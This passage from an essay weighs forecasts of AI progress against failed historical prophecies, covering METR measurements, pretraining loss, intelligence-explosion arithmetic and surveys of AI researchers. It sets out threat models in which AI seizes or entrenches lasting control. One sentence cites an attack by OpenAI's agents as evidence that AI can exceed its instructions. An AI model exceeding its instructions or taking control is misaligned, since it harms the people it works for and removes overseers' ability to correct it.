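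The tasks behind the original trend all involved software engineering or research, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges. Measuring tasks by how long they take people also affects the shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks become steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

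*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. For example, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

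The gap between tests and ordinary work may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. Other people made those extrapolations by converting scores on a broader index of AI ability, so the comparison does not show that METR mismeasured its tasks. It does suggest that people should not treat a horizon on test tasks as the length of job they can give a model at work.

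### The speed-up of 2026

The most dramatic recent curve concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before its makers train it to follow instructions or solve problems. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how pretraining loss is measured. A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, which is 0 if the model was certain of the right word, 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 2.3 if it was one tenth. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average loss over every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, and a lower value means the model predicts the text better.

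In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures on how well its models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is the best guide to progress overall. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the probability that a new model typically gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year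 after it.

The steeper line covers less than ten months and only a few models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the figures are adjusted for that.

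Even if the speed-up is real, it may not last. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and the loss should fall more slowly after that.

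According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, several measures of AI ability began rising faster in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly moving at the time. One index showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that this was a single acceleration that reached Anthropic later, though someone who saw both changes might count two.

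The loss and the measures of ability can diverge because the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and its makers reward success. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke from its trend while two indices of ability did not, according to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain this gap, METR's researchers tentatively suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

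Almost every measure shows AI improving over several years, so the general direction is well established. The measures differ on the rate of improvement and on when it changed, and forecasts of a date depend on both. For example, someone who followed only the loss would have thought in 2025 that AI had stalled and in 2026 that it had sped up sharply.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot modeled human population, which is much easier to define because everyone agrees on what counts as one person. They published their equation in *Science* in 1960 under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

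They started from the usual equation for a population without migration, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is births minus deaths per person per year. If a stays constant, the population grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because animals compete for food. The number of fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, rises quickly at first and then levels off.

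The three researchers thought people were different because they can communicate. A larger human population can form larger coalitions, invent more, and do better against nature, so they assumed that growth per head rises with population: a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. Solving the equation gives

N = K / τ^k

where K is another constant and τ is the number of years left before the date at which N becomes infinite. They fitted K, k and the date to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards, after removing estimates that seemed to have been copied from one another. The result was

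N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

with the date at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average.

Since k is very close to 1, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. From 1958, with 69 years left, the next doubling would take about 35 years, the one after that 17, then 9, then 4. An unlimited number of doublings fits into the 69 years, so the curve reaches infinity at the end of them, whereas exponential growth remains finite at every date.

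The equation also appeared to pass a test of stability. The researchers calculated that, with the population data available in their own times, Charlemagne would have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" was not entirely serious. A date 87% of the way through 2026 falls on Friday 13 November, and the title gives that exact day despite the margin of error. The paper reassured pessimists that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve because "They will be squeezed to death." Its practical point was that people should control population growth, with a device it called a "peoplo-stat". Treating the paper as a sincere prophecy that failed would be unfair, but the data and the fit were genuine.

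The date passed three weeks ago, when a little over eight billion people were alive. The table compares the equation's results with rounded mid-year United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population, equation (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Yearly growth, equation | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
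| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 | 15.5% | 1.0% |

For the first three decades, the population was larger than the equation predicted. Its growth rate fell below the equation's in the 1970s, nearly twenty years before the total did. Anyone who checked only the total in 1990 would have found it within 4% of the prediction and might have worried.

Population growth stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. Better food and medicine had kept lowering death rates while birth rates stayed high, so the population's growth rate had kept rising. After the 1960s, women in most of the world had smaller families as more children survived, more girls went to school and contraceptives became easier to get. The average fell from about five births per woman to fewer than two and a half. The 1960 paper had said that families would need to shrink to just over two children,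 and it mentioned legislation and heavy taxes as ways to achieve this. China used coercion, but in most countries parents made the change without it.

The 24 estimates showed no sign of this. Yet demographers in 1960 already knew that birth rates had fallen in Europe as countries became richer, and some expected the same elsewhere. They knew something about why people have children, which was a better guide to the future than the equation.

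### Henry Adams's square roots

An older forecast used far less data but gave dates almost as precise. The American historian Henry Adams finished "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" in January 1909. His brother Brooks published it after Henry's death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams believed that human thought passes through phases, as water passes from ice to liquid to steam, and that each phase moves faster than the one before.

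In the essay, Adams mentions coal output only to show that the acceleration had become measurable once steam engines turned heat into power. He also estimates that the power at society's disposal was a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800, or ten doublings. He took his dates from a rule he borrowed from electricity and called the law of squares, not from either figure. Under this rule, each phase moves at the square of the previous one's speed, so he made its length the square root of the previous one's length.

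He dated the Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, from 1600 to 1900. By his arithmetic, the square root of 300 is about 17.5, so an Electric Phase would last until 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about 4, so an Ethereal Phase would then "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921." If the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

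The rule fails because its results depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives a phase of 60 months, or five years. Adams would therefore have ended the Electric Phase in 1905, before he wrote the essay, if he had worked in months, and in about 1955 if he had worked in decades. The course of history can't depend on which unit a historian uses, so the rule cannot describe anything real.

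The prediction is also too vague to be proved wrong. Adams believed that after the last phase, thought might stop advancing for an indefinitely long time, or people might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale". An enthusiast for AI could now claim that his date of 2025 was right. Adams said that he was guessing for amusement, and that if one arrangement of the values did not fit the facts, physicists should try another.

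### How far to trust a good fit

The Illinois equation was much better than Adams's rule because it summarised many observations and its results don't depend on the unit. It also predicted the population to within about 15% for forty years, until 2000. Short extrapolations of a long, steady trend often work because whatever is driving the trend usually doesn't change suddenly. That is a fair reason to expect AI models to be noticeably better in a year or two.

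But very different causes can produce data that fit the same curve. The early part of a curve that will level off can look just like exponential growth, and a formula can fit for centuries without including the cause that will end the trend. Extending such a formula far enough usually produces nonsense. The Illinois researchers ran their equation backwards and found that the population would have been one person about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers at the time thought the universe was 24 billion years old. Extending METR's trend gives equally strange results. Starting from 110 minutes, ten years of tenfold annual growth would produce models that can do a task that takes one person about two million years.

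Defenders of the AI claim need the curve to continue only until models reach some finite level, such as doing the work of AI researchers. The Illinois prediction failed because it required the population to grow without limit, but the same equation works well for the more modest question of when the population would reach six billion. It gives 1996, and the population reached that size only about three years later. The AI argument is closer to this second forecast, because it can still be right if the curve bends soon after models reach the required level.

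Six billion people is a definite point on the population scale, but nobody knows what loss, test score or task length would mean that AI can replace researchers. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values. A forecaster can extend the trend accurately and still misjudge what a future model will be able to do.

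The population forecasters and *The Limits to Growth* also used measured growth, so it does not make AI forecasts different in kind from every failed prophecy. The AI forecasts have the advantage of using several measures instead of one, and they don't depend on infinite growth. But they have only years of data, while the population forecasters had centuries, and what they measure is harder to define.

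### What could bend the AI curves

Money limits training compute. If the largest training run costs about $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it would reach about $243 billion after five years and $59 trillion after ten, roughly half of the world's current annual output. Cheaper chips and better methods would help, but spending cannot triple every year for long, as MacAskill's argument about a one-off rise in AI investment also implies.

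Chips and electricity may become scarce earlier, because companies need years to build chip factories, power stations and transmission lines. The systems that train the largest models at the end of this decade may each draw about two gigawatts, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. A shortage of either would probably slow the growth of compute without stopping it.

Data are a less obvious limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the publicly known methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They measured how much compute each model needed to reach a given score on the same ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient.

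If large companies have depended on data to the same extent, their pretraining progress could stall when they run out of good text, since nobody can keep improving a fixed collection indefinitely. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI can fill the gap. They also warn that careful data selection matters more for small models than for large ones, and say they have no positive reason to think that progress is stalling. AI systems that speed up AI research could push back this limit and others.

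Governments and companies could also deliberately flatten the growth curves. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits on pretraining loss and not cross each one until they can monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees two problems with this proposal. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which the limits do not cover, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

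If such limits worked, today's extrapolations would be too high, but as with other averted disasters, that would not prove the warnings false.

A slowdown in AI progress matters to the claim that this era is decisive only if it comes early enough. Running out of money in 2035 would make little difference if AI had already surpassed human researchers in 2030. But if models were still well short of that, progress might slow for decades, leaving a later generation to face the decisive moment, if there is one.

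### From a test score to the long-run future

A rising test score is direct evidence of improvement only on the kind of question tested. In a March 2026 entry in *Notes*, METR's researchers examined code changes that AI agents had written to fix real software and that had passed automatic checks. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. The agents had done something difficult, but the score overstated their usefulness by about a factor of two.

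That gap may close as models improve. But even perfect scores would leave the question of permanence almost untouched.

An example with invented numbers shows how little growth curves can add to the case that AI will settle the long-run future. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will disappoint, a 39% chance that it will be enormously important but leave the long-run future open, and a 1% chance that it will settle that future. They then see the curves and judge them 20 times as likely if AI will be important, in either way, as if it will disappoint. The chance of disappointment falls to about 7%, the chance that AI is important but leaves the future open rises to about 91%, and the chance that it settles the future rises only to about 2.3%.

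Stronger evidence of the same kind would barely raise the last figure. Even if the curves ruled out disappointment, that figure would be only 2.5%, because the odds between the two remaining possibilities would still be 39 to 1. Both predict the same rising scores, so the Bayes factor between them is 1.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would object that the speed of progress matters in itself. Faster change leaves people less time to notice and undo mistakes, so very steep curves should be somewhat more probable in a world where AI settles the future. This objection is reasonable and would raise the Bayes factor above 1. The size of the increase depends on whether institutions set up in a hurry would last, and measurements of AI models contain no information about that.

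## Causal mechanisms and conditional predictions

Defenders of the AI claim say they can explain how rising test scores would lead to control of the future, whereas Miller's followers could not say what would make Christ return. Their explanation has four steps:

1. AI systems come to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Their work makes AI improve faster.
3. Each improvement brings the next one sooner, in an intelligence explosion, until AI far surpasses people.
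4. Whoever or whatever directs those systems gains lasting control of the future, and everyone else loses it.

Each step depends on the ones before it. Someone who gives every step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain a chance of about 41%.

### When feedback accelerates

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the third step in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one. But a feedback loop doesn't necessarily make growth accelerate. Forethought points out that an economy uses some of its goods to build more machines, which produce more goods, and this alone does not speed up growth. Growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

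*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the difference with an imagined AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such researchers. The next doubling is harder and takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, an unlimited number of doublings fits into eight months.

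They summarise the race between harder problems and more researchers in one number, r, which is how many times capability doubles when the total research ever done doubles. One doubling of capability takes 1/r doublings of total research, so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Twice as much capability is now working on it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

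2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings (days) | Time to improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 30, 41, 55, 74 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 30, 27, 24, 22 | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 30, 19, 12, 8 | Under 3 months |

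Any r above 1 gives the same runaway form as the 1960 population equation, in which capability becomes infinite on a definite date. At r = 1.2, that date comes after about nine months. But r would fall at some point, since signals take time to cross a chip and only a finite number of programs can run on it. Nobody knows how much AI would improve before then. Progress could also be fast without an explosion. At r = 0.7, capability grows about thirtyfold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson considered roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in leading systems when they wrote.

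Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing past progress with past human effort. By one estimate that Eth and Davidson cite, the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If total research effort doubled every ten months over the same period (an invented figure), r would be 1.25, but the interval would allow values from 0.7 to 2, a range that includes both a slowdown and an explosion.

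### Evidence from inside the companies

The first step is well under way. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examined research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of their assigned tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

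Automating part of a job may not speed up the whole job much. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the project would still take half as long as before. Eth and Davidson answer that people would move to the tasks AI cannot do. If AI handled 95% of the tasks, human researchers could put twenty times as much effort into the remaining 5%.

The best evidence for the second step is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

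Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

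A faster pace supports the second step only if AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

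Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The case for a difference in kind depends on outsiders being able to check each part of the mechanism, and the redactions weaken that case because METR could check this part but other people have to trust METR.

The redactions also make it harder to know whether a company's public account is complete. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private one it considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly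 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

METR's result was higher than some forecasters expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also explains that outsiders could have missed the change because the scores of Anthropic's public models are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That reading becomes hard to defend only when the unreleased models are included.

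According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind had reported a different result in October. It found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and investment.

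However, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports an interview, published on 29 November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if the gains came after the October analysis. But the analysis rested on measurements and the remark was an executive's judgement, so it is still doubtful that what METR found at Anthropic is happening everywhere.

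### From a doubled pace to an explosion

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much research labour would have to increase to double the pace of progress. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers. If progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.

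Researchers working faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra settles on an increase of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the assumption about experiments also makes compounding harder. If the stock of chips is fixed and experiments matter as much as labour, doubling capability makes research only about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. At r = 1.2, which produced an explosion in the simpler model, each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before.

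Companies keep buying chips, and better software lets them run more experiments on the chips they have. Both could bring the explosion back. METR's result cannot show whether the gains will keep compounding, because progress would speed up when AI first added a lot of labour either way. The pace will keep rising if the gains compound, and otherwise will level off or fall back.

### A sceptical paper from 2025

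A year ago, sceptics could argue that there was no evidence for any step in this causal chain. El Louadi (2025) examined each step in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, and concluded that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness in AI systems, or misalignment that was both lethal and intractable. By his account, self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles, and human researchers had conceived every major new design.

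Two of his arguments were weak even then. He noted that yearly research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU has a maximum score, so the gains had to shrink as models approached it. He also presented a graph of "observed" loss that showed no acceleration. He had calculated the line from the growth in compute, using a known relationship between compute and loss, so it could not have shown acceleration from better research.

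El Louadi's conclusion about the second step is out of date if METR is right about Anthropic. His conclusion about the third step holds, because people still direct much of the research and nobody has seen an AI system improve itself indefinitely without them. Good's mechanism would not produce an intelligence explosion until machines can do most of the research. Most of the sixty years without an explosion are therefore weak evidence either way, although El Louadi thought they should make people more sceptical of one.

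### Control of the future

The last step still has the least evidence. The attack by OpenAI's agents shows that AI can exceed its instructions, but not that AI, or a company that owns it, could keep power for centuries.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which people gradually lose control as AI replaces human workers and so reduces their economic influence, AI-generated material reshapes culture, and states come to rely on AI more than on their citizens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every feedback makes things worse and the people losing their jobs and influence put up no meaningful opposition. He also criticises a model of self-improving AI that openly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

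Jedlička expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheaval, possibly before the AI arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Anticipation could lead voters to demand restrictions, or governments to race for fear that a rival will build powerful AI first. His argument therefore makes any single path to disaster less certain, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

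### The mechanism in *The Limits to Growth*

Failed forecasts had mechanisms too. Landau-Taylor's article in Palladium describes the computer models behind the 1980s fear of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight for years. By his account, smoke from oil fires in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires reached the stratosphere in 2017 but cleared much faster than the models implied. If he is right, outsiders could check the individual steps of the nuclear winter mechanism, and some of those steps were wrong.

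*The Limits to Growth* is a closer parallel because it also rests on feedback. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. Their model, World3, tracked population, industrial capital, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. Growth came from two feedback loops, in which more people had more children and factories produced the means to build more factories. Deaths and worn-out machinery slowed this growth. Some effects, such as the harm from pollution, took decades to appear, so growth could overshoot what the planet could support.

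In the main run, the world starts in 1970 with enough resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. As industry grows, it uses up the richest deposits and has to put more capital into extracting what is left. Eventually it cannot replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output collapses, food production and medical care decline with it, and the population falls during the twenty-first century. When the researchers doubled the resources, pollution ended growth instead. They tried recycling, cleaner industry and better harvests in other runs, but growth still stopped before 2100.

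The book's figures for aluminium show how strongly such results depend on growth continuing. If a reserve would last s years at a constant rate of use, and use grows by a fraction g each year, it lasts

ln(1 + gs) / g

years. Known reserves of aluminium would have lasted 100 years at the 1970 rate, but only 31 with the book's growth rate of 6.4% a year. Even if the true reserves were five times as large, they would have lasted 55 years, until about 2025.

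Both dates have passed, and companies now produce about seven times as much aluminium a year as they did in 1970. Use grew by less than 4% a year. Known reserves increased because they include only what companies have found and can mine at a profit, and companies search for more when they need it. The forecast included the larger figure to allow for this, but five times was not enough.

World3 had no prices to encourage people to look for new deposits or to use less of a scarce material. It also left continuous technical progress out of several parts of the economy. In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex found that adding it to those parts postponed the collapse indefinitely. The loops that drove growth were real, but the model's results depended on leaving out some of the ways people respond to scarcity. Jedlička makes the same criticism of arguments about gradual loss of control to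 AI.

It is still too early to call the whole model a failure. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared several of its runs with what had happened since and found that two fitted the data best. In one, pollution causes a collapse, and in the other, technology prevents the worst. The two had not yet diverged enough for her to choose between them using the data. Forecasters face the same problem with r, since a slowdown and an explosion can begin with the same speed-up.

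The failure of predictions about scarcity does not straightforwardly support scepticism about AI. If human inventiveness overcame the shortages that World3 predicted, sceptics need a separate reason to think that AI researchers will stop finding better methods. The same history gives some hope that people would also find ways to control AI, though AI, unlike metals and sewage, might resist control.

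A mechanism alone therefore does not make the AI argument different in kind, but it might if people could measure the mechanism's critical number in advance. Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor layer by layer in Chicago in 1942, counting neutrons as they went, and worked out beforehand which layer would make the chain reaction sustain itself. The corresponding number for AI is r, and nobody can yet say whether it is above or below the threshold.

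### Popper on prediction and prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in a 1948 lecture, *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*, that scientific predictions are normally conditional. A physicist who knows the mechanism can predict that water in a kettle will boil if someone heats it enough. To prophesy unconditionally that the water will boil, the physicist must also know that someone will heat it.

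Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system repeats its movements and almost nothing from outside disturbs them. Popper argued that societies are not like this, so nobody can justify long-range prophecies about them. His main target was Marx, who based his prophecy on a causal mechanism. Marx expected competition to concentrate wealth in fewer hands and make workers poorer until they revolted. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper replied that Marx had underestimated how much workers could gain from trade unions and new laws.

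In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper added that trends are not laws. A law holds whenever its conditions are met, but a trend lasts only as long as the circumstances that sustain it. A population trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade. He accused believers in historical destiny of forgetting that trends depend on circumstances and treating them as if they could not stop.

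Popper argues in the same book that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. This applies directly to AI, since the value of r depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. A forecaster could answer that one can predict the rate of discovery without predicting the discoveries, and that efficiency has improved fairly steadily for years. This steady improvement is a reasonable basis for a short-term forecast, but by Popper's standard it is a trend, and the move from human to AI researchers would change the circumstances that sustain it.

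Claims about AI differ a good deal when sorted in this way:

| Claim | Kind | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| If AI does all AI research and each doubling takes less time than the last, progress will accelerate | Conditional | None about the arithmetic, but a lot about whether the condition will hold |
| If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die | Conditional | Whether tests on weaker systems reveal how stronger ones would behave |
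| AI will match an AI company's own researchers during 2027 if development continues on its current path | Trend, with its condition stated | Whether money, chips, data and governments allow the path to continue |
| Technology will keep accelerating through wars and depressions, as Kurzweil insists | Trend treated as a law | What sustains the trend |
| AI will inevitably succeed humanity, as Sutton argues | Unconditional prophecy | How anyone could know this whatever people decide |

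Popper contrasted a forecast that a typhoon is coming with a prediction that a shelter will withstand a typhoon only if it is built in a certain way. He had more respect for the second kind, which tells people what they can do. The warning about building superintelligence is closer to that kind. The people who issue it want no one to build superintelligence, and if no one does, the absence of a disaster would not refute them. But the warning is also hard to test, because the only complete test is to build the system.

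The claim that AI makes this era decisive combines a conditional prediction with a prophecy. The conditional prediction is that if people build AI powerful enough to entrench someone's values, the results will last. The prophecy is that people will build such AI in the present period. A worldwide ban that lasted three centuries would falsify the prophecy but not the conditional prediction. The decision to impose the ban might itself have been one of the most important in history, but it would have left the long-run future open.

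Miller's prophecy was unconditional, since nothing his followers did could have hastened or delayed Christ's return. Many AI warnings differ from his prophecy because they are conditional, but *The Limits to Growth* was conditional too. It predicted that growth would end within a hundred years if the trends of its time continued unchanged.

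## Expert endorsement and revelation as grounds for belief

Someone who cannot check whether gains in AI research will compound, or whether a regime run with AI would last, can still ask what experts think. Defenders of the claim that AI makes this era decisive say this distinguishes it from failed prophecies, because Hinton, Bengio and others who helped create the technology are among those raising the alarm. But the views of a few famous researchers don't show what the rest of the field believes.

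### What AI researchers say

Few AI researchers name extinction as their greatest worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 to complete a questionnaire in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. (Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started.) When respondents were asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, and 4.0% named the difficulty of aligning or controlling it. The most common answer was deliberate malicious use, at 10.6%.

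A person's main worry doesn't show how likely they think each risk is, though. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity might still worry more about misinformation, which is already common. The answers also come from a time when AI systems did very little AI research.

An older survey did ask for probabilities. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. All had published in six leading conferences and journals. The survey included the question of how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, whether the question set no time limit or a limit of a hundred years.

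This wording is closer to the pivotality claim than a question about extinction alone would be, because permanent disempowerment would be a form of value lock-in. But it leaves out futures in which a human group locks in its values while most people live well, so a researcher could answer 0% and still think AI will settle the long-run future.

The answers also depended on the question's wording. The median rose to 10% when the question mentioned only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, although a narrower set of disasters cannot be more likely than a wider one. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because different people answered each version and many chose round numbers. The share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median.

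Researchers' answers about timing were much more inconsistent. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same odds for every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close together.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. If many other sceptics also declined, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

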